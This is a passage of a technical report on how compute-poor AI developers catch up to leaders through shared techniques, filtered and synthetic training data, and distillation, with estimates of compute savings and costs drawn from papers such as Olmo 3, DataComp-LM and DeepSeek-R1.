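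These results suggest that many techniques spread slowly or not at all, but part of the apparent secret sauce may be compute that the study doesn't count. Like most estimates of catch-up progress, it counts only the compute used to train the model itself (6ND), so a model distilled from a larger one looks very efficient because the larger model's compute is left out. Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among the possible ingredients of secret sauce.

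Nvidia made Minitron 4B, for example, by cutting down a larger model and using distillation to restore the performance, rather than training from scratch. Its listed compute of about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP therefore corresponds to only 100 billion tokens. A developer without the larger model couldn't have done this with the same compute, so the 50-fold fall overstates what Nvidia's techniques alone would achieve for that developer.

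Leaving out the teacher model could also help explain why developers differ less at the frontier, where there may be no stronger model to learn from. Whether a gain comes from a technique or a teacher matters to a developer with little compute, because it can't use a technique it doesn't know but may be able to download a teacher model or pay for access to one.

The study also appears to overcount the compute of some mixture-of-experts models. Its figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches the model's 671 billion total parameters rather than its 37 billion active ones, and is about 18 times too high. This makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was and weakens a check on the finding about the frontier. When the team removed closed models whose compute was a rough outside estimate, V3 became the top model, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B by the study's count. Counting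 only active parameters, V3 had about four times as much, which at the fitted rate would explain roughly a quarter of the improvement in log-odds.

Among the leading closed developers, the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also so uncertain that their true advantage over small developers could be zero. The main analysis excludes reasoning models. When the ten in the data are included, progress at the frontier appears to depend less on compute.

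### Leading developers publish less

Google published the transformer in 2017, but a DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* in 2025, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Nolan reports that Zeki's researchers think the stricter rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. If so, secrecy might lead some researchers to leave and take their knowledge with them.

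*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new questions and newly included companies may account for some of the drop. Developers disclosed especially little about training data and training compute, but tended to publish their evaluations of capabilities and risks. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment fit this pattern.

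Chinese developers still publish much more. DeepSeek's 2026 reports on V4 and V4.1-Flash give parameter counts, token counts and architectural details. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he wants to prove to other Chinese engineers that domestic teams can deliver "hardcore innovation", according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the View from China*. Open weights have also spread by example. Baidu cited DeepSeek when it abandoned its commitment to closed models. However, Alibaba keeps its best models closed.

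There is some evidence that American companies use what Chinese developers release. Hsiao reported in July 2026 that prominent US developers have built products on Chinese open models (*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). An older example is rotary position embedding, a Chinese technique that Meta used in Llama 3.

It's harder to show that the leading closed developers have adopted recent Chinese techniques. In *The AI Race Just Got Awkward*, the anonymous blogger insufferable.dev (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic copied DeepSeek's methods for shrinking the memory a model needs to work with long texts. DeepSeek has cut this memory about 437-fold since its first model. The blogger's evidence is that both companies cut their prices for reusing text a model has already processed, by 80% at OpenAI and 60% at Anthropic. But competition, better chips or the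 companies' own research could also explain the lower prices. Closed developers don't publish their methods, so outsiders would struggle to detect such borrowing even if it were common.

### Why copying need not close the gap

In Epoch AI's analysis, Ho argues that copying doesn't favour compute-poor developers nearly enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Leading companies also read academic papers and can study open models. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but they also move from universities to the richest companies. Ho cites an economics paper which found that when other firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rose by 2% to 3%. Ho acknowledges that market value isn't a measure of compute efficiency, but an effect of that size is far smaller than a follower would need.

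Even perfect sharing would leave a gap. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and private techniques that save 3x, while the follower has different techniques that save 1.5x. The leader's effective compute is then 20 times the follower's. If they share everything and the savings multiply, both save 4.5x and the gap shrinks to the tenfold difference in compute.

This exchange still triples the follower's effective compute. But if the follower publishes its techniques and the leader doesn't, the leader gets the full 4.5x saving while the follower stays at 1.5x, and the gap grows from 20-fold to 30-fold.

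## Curated and synthetic training data

Training data is easier to share than a technique, because anyone can download a finished *corpus* (a large collection of text) and train on it, while a developer that reads about a technique still has to make it work. Better text lets a model reach the same performance with less compute, so published corpora may be among the cheapest ways for developers with little compute to train more efficiently. But the leading companies now pay for a lot of data that they don't publish.

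### From web pages to a corpus

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and code along with its models, turned these pages into a corpus.

The team first extracted the readable text from each page's code, then used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages of extreme length and pages not in English. It then removed repeated text, a step called *deduplication*. Software found exact copies by comparing a short fingerprint of each page, and near-copies by checking how much their contents overlapped. It also cut extra copies of long passages that recur on many pages, such as headers.

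| Step | Documents left |
| --- | --- |
| Start | 252.6 billion |
| Simple rules | 38.8 billion |
| Exact copies removed | 12.8 billion |
| Near-copies removed | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages removed | 9.7 billion |
| Chosen for training | 3.2 billion |

To choose the final pages, the team trained a *classifier*, a small program that learns from examples to sort text, and used it to score each page's quality. The good examples included chatbot conversations and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, while the bad examples were ordinary web pages. Another classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics.

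To decide how much of each topic to include, the team then trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted equations to predict test results from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best predicted results. That mixture had much more science and software than the web does. The team's rule of thumb is five tiny models per topic, or 120 for 24 topics. Each takes about 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so all 120 would cost between $80 and $360 at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume. Within each topic, the team dropped the worst pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. With academic papers, code and mathematics added, the corpus came to 5.9 trillion tokens.

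### Why better data saves compute

Under the rule C = 6ND, training on a token from a spam page takes as much compute as training on one from a physics textbook. If a model learns more from each token, it needs fewer tokens to reach a given performance, and the reduction in compute counts as a compute-equivalent gain.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, measured such savings by changing the data and keeping the training recipe fixed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of their corpus, DCLM-Baseline, scored 38.3% on MMLU. The same model, trained instead on twice as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another filtered corpus, scored 37.3%. On that test, DCLM-Baseline saved at least half the compute.

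In a longer run of 2.6 trillion tokens, the team's model reached 64% with 6.6 times less compute than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which reached 66%. The compute ratio probably overstates the effect of the data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, far more than the roughly 20 that the Chinchilla rule recommends, and the last tokens in such a long run add little.

The details of the filter mattered a great deal. The best of the methods Li and colleagues compared was fastText, a simple classifier that doesn't need a GPU. When its good examples were instructions with answers and posts from the same Reddit forum, the resulting model averaged 41.0 across 22 tests. When they were Wikipedia articles, the average was 35.7. People's judgements of quality were a poor guide to which pages would help.

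Small groups can do research on how to prepare training data. Across ten ways of preparing it, results from models with 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at about 400 million and 0.98 with results at 3 billion. The smallest test takes 26 H100-hours, or about $50 at the price of $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues use.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, further reduced the compute needed to test datasets for larger models. They continue training a nearly finished one-billion-parameter model with the candidate text as 30% of the mix, rather than training a new model for each candidate dataset. A test takes 110 H100-hours, compared with 1,200 for training from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Producing the nearly finished model takes 1.1 trillion tokens, or about 13,000 H100-hours at the same speed, but the developer has to do this only once. Filtering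 also takes little compute. Their classifier can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on 80 ordinary processors, while one based on a language model would need 6,000 H100-hours.

### Data compared with model design

An experiment published in September 2026 measured how much compute better data and better model designs had each saved since 2019. The researchers chose one open model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to Wang and colleagues' UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained combinations of recipe and corpus at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best model size at each.

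The researchers couldn't compare the models' losses because the models had learned from different text. Instead, they used scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. For each newer recipe or corpus, they found the smallest amount of compute needed to match the 2019 version's score, then divided the 2019 version's compute by that amount to get the saving.

At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 corpus gave a 12.0x compute saving and the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7x saving, so the saving from data was 3.24 times as large.

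The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. Adding one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores, and interactions between the two and noise in the tests account for the rest. A developer can therefore expect most of the benefit of a new corpus without changing its model design. The compute savings don't multiply, though. The researchers estimate the joint saving at 1.57x a year, or 15x over six years, while the product of the separate savings, 12.0x and 3.7x, is 44x.

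Beren, a blogger with experience in the field, had earlier proposed nearly the same experiment and predicted that the data would matter more. Beren's example was Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture as Meta's much weaker Llama 2.

The result doesn't necessarily contradict the work of Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most of the gains in pre-training to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The 2026 experiment couldn't have detected either change, because all its recipes are transformers and the researchers chose the best model size for each one. A member of Gundlach's team, replying to a discussion of Beren's argument, also wrote that the team made no claim in the study about what explains improvements in capabilities more broadly.

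The 2026 result also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a corpus that includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, appeared to do much worse than OpenWebText. The researchers suspect that OLMES tests little of what models learn from the Pile. Different training data would probably do best on a benchmark of coding or hard problems. The researchers also tuned little besides the learning rate, so they consider the figure for model recipes more uncertain than its error bars suggest.

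### Why the savings may shrink in larger runs

The 2026 experiment used very small compute budgets, the largest about 1/10,000 of the compute used in the longest DataComp-LM run. The researchers think data quality may matter less in large models, because a small model has little spare capacity for low-quality text, while a large one may be able to absorb it and still learn from the good text.

Strict filtering also leaves so few tokens that a leading developer would have to repeat them dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger corpus of lower average quality. The shortage is worse because leading developers train models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, to make them cheaper to run. Improvements in model design may also matter more in large runs than the experiment suggests, because much of the design work went into keeping huge runs stable and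 fitting them into memory, and small runs have neither problem.

Good data seems to help small developers more than large ones. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10^23 FLOP needs about 0.6 trillion tokens and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion. UltraFineWeb has roughly 1 trillion English tokens, so the smaller developer could choose to train on just the best part of it, while the larger one would have to go through all of it about 18 times. If the savings from better data do shrink as runs grow, they narrow the gap between large and small developers, whereas the switch to transformers widened it.

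Wang and colleagues point out that FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, beat the much larger FineWeb on a common-sense test after 8 billion tokens of training. After 380 billion tokens, FineWeb was ahead on that test and two others.

### Text that models write

*Synthetic data* is training text that a model has written or rewritten. One method is *rephrasing*, in which a model turns an existing page into a different format, such as questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the model doesn't need much knowledge of its own.

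Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had models of several sizes rewrite web pages as mathematical word problems. They mixed the rewritten text half and half with original text and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each mixture. The trained model averaged 15.3 on 12 tests when the rewriting model had 1 billion parameters, and 14.8 when the rewriting model had 27 billion. A model of the same size trained only on text from DCLM-Baseline averaged 13.8.

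The format of the rephrased text mattered more than which model wrote it. Nvidia rephrased about two trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC, using five formats. Only the question-and-answer format beat the DCLM text in these tests. Ettinger and colleagues separately reached the same conclusion while preparing Olmo 3, and left out the other four formats.

Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to generate FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 H100-hours. That would cost $29,000 at $2 an hour. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, used a 70-billion-parameter model and took about 352,000 hours, or $700,000. At the speeds in *DataComp-LM*, training a 7-billion-parameter model once on 486 billion tokens would take about 13,000 H100-hours, so even the cheaper method uses slightly more compute than a small training run. A developer that downloads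 FinePhrase avoids the cost of generating the text.

Niklaus and colleagues warn that some of the improvement in scores may only reflect practice with the format of the tests. Training on text rewritten as tables, each with a question and answer, raised the score on one reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on a common-sense test. Models trained only on rewritten text did worse than those trained on a mixture, in all four new formats the team tested. Synthetic text can also be too repetitive. One writer model began 76% of its outputs with the same word, and its text was less useful than that of a model that followed the instructions less faithfully.

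*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, reports much larger savings. A model with 8 billion parameters needed 23.2 billion training tokens to match its performance with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a corpus with little filtering. That is a saving of 7.7x, or 2.7x compared with Nvidia's best rephrased text. These figures leave out the compute for rephrasing, and DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation. The company also lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using or benefiting from rephrased text, so the method is useful to developers with very different budgets.

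A model can also write textbook passages, stories or exercises from scratch. The knowledge in the text then has to come from that model, so a strong model helps, and the method overlaps with distillation. Microsoft's early Phi models, which trained partly on such text, outperformed models up to ten times their size. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems, with solutions, for each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Adding this text raised the MATH score by 13.2 points, though much of that gain probably wouldn't carry over to other subjects.

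For problems with checkable answers, a developer can filter the model's output automatically. The model attempts each problem many times, a program compares the final answer with the right one or runs the code, and the developer trains on the attempts that pass. As in reinforcement learning, this works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds once in 20 attempts, each good example takes about 20 attempts to produce. Attempts that reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning can also pass.

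Synthetic data doesn't have to be language. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial sequences before normal pre-training. This saved a 3-billion-parameter model at least 21 billion tokens, in a study where pre-training ran to at most 100 billion. Earlier researchers thought the sequences taught something like grammar, but the team found no consistent evidence for that.

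### What is free and what costs money

A developer with little compute can now download nearly everything it needs for pre-training. The Olmo 3 release includes about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, the final mixture, the classifiers and the deduplication software. About 89% of the 3.5 trillion pre-training tokens for *KORMo* (2025), a Korean model, came from four English datasets based on DCLM, UltraFineWeb and Nemotron-CC. Leading companies can download the same text, so it doesn't help a follower overtake them, but it makes their older capabilities cheaper to reach.

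Olmo 3 gives an idea of what free data and a modest budget can achieve. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, excluding earlier research. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B is the same size but was trained on about six times as many tokens. After three more weeks of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, Olmo 3.1 scored 78% on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam, against 71% for Qwen 3. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, Olmo 3.1 scored lower, with 58% against 67%.

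Public web text doesn't fully explain these results. After the main run, Olmo 3 trained on another 100 billion tokens, about 58% of which Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. Some of the synthetic data came from Alibaba's and Google's models, and Olmo's training cost doesn't include the compute used to train them.

Licences can add to the cost. Two useful datasets, one of mathematics and one of code, carried restrictions because their makers had used Meta's Llama models to write them. The Olmo team paid for the compute to recreate both with other models. The new mathematics data worked slightly better than the original. The new code data raised the score on a programming test by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original. It matched the original's gain only when the team used more of it.

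Data from experts costs far more. Leading developers pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write problems, demonstrate solutions and write grading criteria. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Beren roughly estimates that the suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had about $1 billion in revenue, mostly from labelling data for large AI companies. Each supplier's revenue is about seven times MiniMax's annual spending on R&D compute.

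Companies also buy or build *reinforcement learning environments*, which are simulated tasks with a way to score the result. Some are near-exact copies of websites such as Amazon or Airbnb, where a model can practise without placing real orders. An environment for mathematics needs little more than a list of problems and answers, but one for a realistic office task needs working software, plausible files and a grader that the model can't easily fool. Even companies with plenty of compute can run short of environments. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) argued that a lack of useful environments was limiting how far developers could scale up reinforcement learning, but that the shortage would probably ease soon.

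### Private data and the speed of catching up

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) argues that data explains why trailing developers catch up with the frontier within months. Anyone with access to a leading model can train on its answers, but can't use them to extract its hyperparameters or architectural details. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if hidden training tricks were driving progress.

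This reasoning underestimates how well techniques spread, since R1's training method, latent attention and Muon all moved between developers too. Quick catch-up could result from either data or techniques leaking easily, so it can't show which matters more.

The growth of private data gives a better test. Patel describes an industry that earns billions of dollars a year from expert data. If followers needed their own copies of that data, they should be falling further behind as the leaders spend more. *Are open models catching up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports the opposite. It divides recent progress into eras, each starting with a closed model that introduced a major advance. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match that first model. This fits Patel's view that followers can get much of what a developer paid for from its model's answers.

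However, the comparison is with the first model of each era, which the leaders have usually surpassed by the time others match it. The result also depends on which benchmarks SemiAnalysis chose. Followers can tailor their training data to well-known tests, especially in mathematics and coding, where programs can check the answers, but they have less chance to do this for office tasks that only private environments cover. Forethought notes that skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer poorly to other tasks, so a follower may need to collect a leader's answers separately for each kind of work.

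Epoch AI thinks a developer with little compute could get past the frontier through efficiency only by improving its own algorithms and data faster than richer rivals do. Public corpora make good filtering affordable, but they don't include the newest expert data. A developer that can't afford to buy this data has to wait until a leader releases a model trained on it, then train its own model on that model's answers.

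## How distillation works and how much compute it saves

Training on another model's answers is one form of distillation. A student model can also learn from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to each possible next token, or from the teacher's grades for the student's own attempts. Some of these methods need the teacher's parameters, while others need only text that a developer can get from a paid service.

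### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. An image classifier assigns a probability to every category, including the wrong ones. Given a picture of a BMW, it might assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one for "carrot". These *soft targets* contain information about which things resemble each other that is missing from the label "BMW" alone.

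"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors on the test images after ordinary training, but 74 when it also learned to match a larger network, which made 67. In another experiment, the small network's training images included no 3s. With one setting adjusted to correct for the missing digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

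For a language model, the categories are the possible next tokens. The loss at each position in the text is

L = −τ² × Σ p(a) log q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, where p(a) is the teacher's probability for the token and q(a) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two match. The software divides both models' raw scores by the temperature τ before converting them to probabilities, so a higher τ makes unlikely tokens count more. If the teacher's scores for two tokens differ by 5, the higher-scoring token is 148 times as probable as the other at τ = 1, but only 2.7 times at τ = 5.

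Developers can mix this loss with the ordinary one, which uses only the token that actually came next:

L_total = (1 − λ) × L_ordinary + λ × L

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that τ = 1 worked best for language models, and that learning from the teacher alone (λ = 1) did about as well as any mixture. To calculate the loss, a developer needs the teacher's parameters or a service that reports the teacher's probabilities. The teacher and student also normally have to divide text into the same tokens.

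### Learning from the teacher's text

A simpler method keeps the ordinary loss and uses the teacher's answers as training text. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) explains that each answer is a sample from the teacher's probabilities, so training on many answers moves the student towards those probabilities even though the developer never sees them. The method therefore works with closed models. For reasoning tasks, however, Nathan Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the answers would be very hard to train on without the teacher's reasoning, which some closed developers hide.

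A student model that trains only on the teacher's text also isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes. One early error in an answer can lead to a situation that none of its training examples covered.

### Grading the student's own attempts

*On-policy distillation* addresses this problem by having the student write the attempts and the teacher grade every token. In the basic version, which *ErrOPD* (2026) describes, the grade for a token y is

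A = log p(y) − log q(y)

If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the grade is +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02 and the student 0.5, the grade is −3.2, and training makes it much less likely.

Reinforcement learning usually gives a single reward for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. On-policy distillation grades each token, which gives the student far more information about where it went wrong. Alibaba found that on-policy distillation for Qwen3 took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

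Leading developers now use this method mostly to combine their own specialist models, as DeepSeek did for V4. Nvidia used more than ten specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These teachers are usually the same size as the student, and the developer must first train each one with reinforcement learning. A small developer saves more compute when it can download a teacher that someone else has trained.

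| Method | What the student learns from | What the developer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probability for every possible token | Teacher's parameters, or its reported probabilities |
| Fine-tuning on text | The teacher's written answers and reasoning | Text only |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's grade for each token the student writes | Teacher's parameters, or its probabilities for the student's text |

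### Why the student needs less compute

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to find good solutions by trial and error. DeepSeek's full-size run had 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. To make training data for its students, DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 answer each reasoning problem several times and kept only the correct answers. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. A student can learn from these examples without repeating the search that produced them.

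*DeepSeek-R1* gives enough detail to estimate the cost. The 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on all of them once takes

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) ≈ 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP

DeepSeek made two or three passes through the data. Three passes take 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/1,600 of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1, and would cost between $3,000 and $14,000 at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume. DeepSeek also used 5,000 GPU hours to create the examples, which adds about $10,000.

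The ratio of 1,600 leaves out the student's pre-training. DeepSeek started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Pre-training Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so if Alibaba trained the 32B model on as much text, pre-training it took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. On that estimate, the finished student took almost as much compute to train as R1 did. Distillation greatly reduced the compute needed for the last stage of training, and DeepSeek saved the rest because Alibaba gave away its base model.

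Successful solutions don't fully explain why distillation works. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), a teacher with extra reinforcement learning improved its students even when they trained only on problems the teacher had failed to solve. A teacher trained with the same recipe as the student didn't help, even on problems it always solved. The student may be learning more about how to approach problems than about particular solutions.

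### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek trained students of several sizes on the same examples. The compute column in this table adds rough estimates, on the assumption that Alibaba trained all its Qwen2.5 base models on the same amount of text. The two smallest students started from versions with extra training in mathematics, so their true totals are higher than these estimates.

| Model | Total training compute (FLOP) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
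| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 32 billion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 14 billion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 7 billion | 8 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 1.5 billion | 2 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

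As the student models get smaller, scores on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, barely fall until the smallest student. Scores on AIME, the science questions in GPQA and the coding problems in LiveCodeBench fall much further. A developer that cared only about problems like those in MATH-500 could choose a student that uses a fifth of R1's compute and lose less than five points, but that student scores 22 points below R1 on GPQA.

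DeepSeek says it trained these students by ordinary fine-tuning on text, although Epoch AI describes them as trained on R1's probabilities. A developer with access only to R1's written reasoning could therefore have done the same thing.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student. The distilled student also scored higher on the other three tests. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, but a developer that can download R1 or its outputs doesn't need to supply that compute.

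### Training on a thousand examples

A student model may need far fewer than 800,000 examples. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could answer, then chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning.

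Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour, and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The team then raised the score to 56.7%, compared with 60.0% for the Gemini teacher, by making the model think for longer. Whenever the model was about to finish its reasoning, their software replaced the marker that ends it with the word "Wait", and the model often went on to find and correct a mistake.

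The choice of examples seemed to matter more than the number. A model trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7%. One trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3%, but training took 394 GPU hours, compared with seven for 1,000. These differences amount to only a few problems, because the exam has 30, each worth 3.3 points. The $14 excludes the cost of producing and filtering the 59,000 examples.

An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the chosen solutions correct, which fits the finding that student models can learn from unsuccessful teacher models. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the base model had already learned to reason from its pre-training text, and that the 1,000 examples only activated the ability. If so, a distillation run that uses little compute can't replace good pre-training, and a developer with a weak base model shouldn't expect the same result.

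### From imitating style to learning to reason

An influential 2023 study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

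On tests with definite answers, however, the students did no better than their base models at factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy, and the crowd workers often missed the errors. In one example, ChatGPT and a student both explained a machine-learning method with an introduction and a list of differences, but the student's explanation was entirely wrong.

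Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a student on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about facts in Wikipedia, it quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. A larger base model also helped far more than additional imitation data. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either a better base model or an enormous and more varied set of examples.

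Qwen2.5 gave later developers a much stronger base than the 2023 models, and DeepSeek's training set, at 4.3 billion tokens, was nearly 30 times the size of the largest in the 2023 study. DeepSeek's examples also contained long reasoning, which the ChatGPT conversations generally lacked, and DeepSeek could check many of the answers automatically. Imitating the teacher's style can't explain the students' results on AIME and GPQA, because graders mark only the final answer. The 2023 study's conclusion therefore no longer holds for reasoning, although its warnings about weak base models and narrow gains still apply.

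### How large the saving is

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that distillation could let a developer come very close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute. The distilled models in Ho's comparison reached their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute, and their MATH scores with orders of magnitude less. Narrow tests can be misleading, however. The smallest model distilled from R1 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on MATH-500 by 83.9% to 74.6%, though Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4o took at least 50 times as much compute to train. On GPQA, the smaller model scored 33.8% against GPT-4o's 49.9%. Part of its advantage in mathematics comes from reasoning at length, which GPT-4o doesn't do.

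Ho's estimate for broad abilities applies to a student that keeps about 95% of the teacher's performance across many areas, and the evidence for it is indirect. One example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the full versions, judging from their speed. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the smaller model does considerably worse on some benchmarks. Another example is Olmo 3, which trained on a sixth as many tokens as its strongest rivals. That is an upper bound on the saving from distillation, because the team also improved other parts of the training. A reduction in parameters or tokens also doesn't always reduce FLOP by the same factor.

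Controlled experiments give a clearer answer for pre-training, where a student learns from a teacher's probabilities on billions of tokens of ordinary text. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. With the usual approximations, their count of the total compute is

C = 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher to produce probabilities, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

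A developer that downloads a teacher avoids the third term, but the second term can still be large. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, producing the probabilities takes 3.3 times as much compute as training the student. Fine-tuning on a few billion tokens takes so little compute that this extra amount hardly matters. Over a whole pre-training run, producing the probabilities could use up most of a small developer's budget, unless someone has already published them.

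The experiments also showed that even when a teacher already exists, ordinary training catches up with distillation once the student has enough compute or data. This threshold is higher for larger students. If the developer has to train the teacher as well, and uses it for only one student, ordinary training always gives a better result for the same total compute. Distillation reduces the compute a follower needs to reach a capability mainly because another developer has already trained the teacher.

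### What students lose

A smaller model can store fewer facts, and distillation seems to favour reasoning over knowledge. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) tested this in *mid-training*, a stage between pre-training and post-training. Compared with ordinary training, distillation improved reasoning but worsened factual recall in a student with 1 billion parameters. The teachers with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters knew more than the student, so a lack of knowledge in the teachers can't explain the loss. The loss may be avoidable, because a moderate amount of distillation during pre-training improved both abilities, as did a modified method called Switch Distillation during mid-training.

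Distilled models can score well on reasoning benchmarks despite these losses, because those benchmarks test little factual knowledge. Ho notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of recall, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

### Choosing a teacher

The strongest teacher doesn't always produce the best student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. Teachers from an unfamiliar model family, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, also tended to produce weaker students. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the most capable teacher was the least effective for a student with 1.7 billion parameters. That teacher's grades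 didn't reliably separate the student's correct attempts from its wrong ones.

A small model may be unable to follow reasoning that a stronger model can follow easily. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing this directly by showing the student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish it. One remedy is to fine-tune the student on some of the teacher's text before on-policy distillation begins. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this rescued training runs that otherwise failed.

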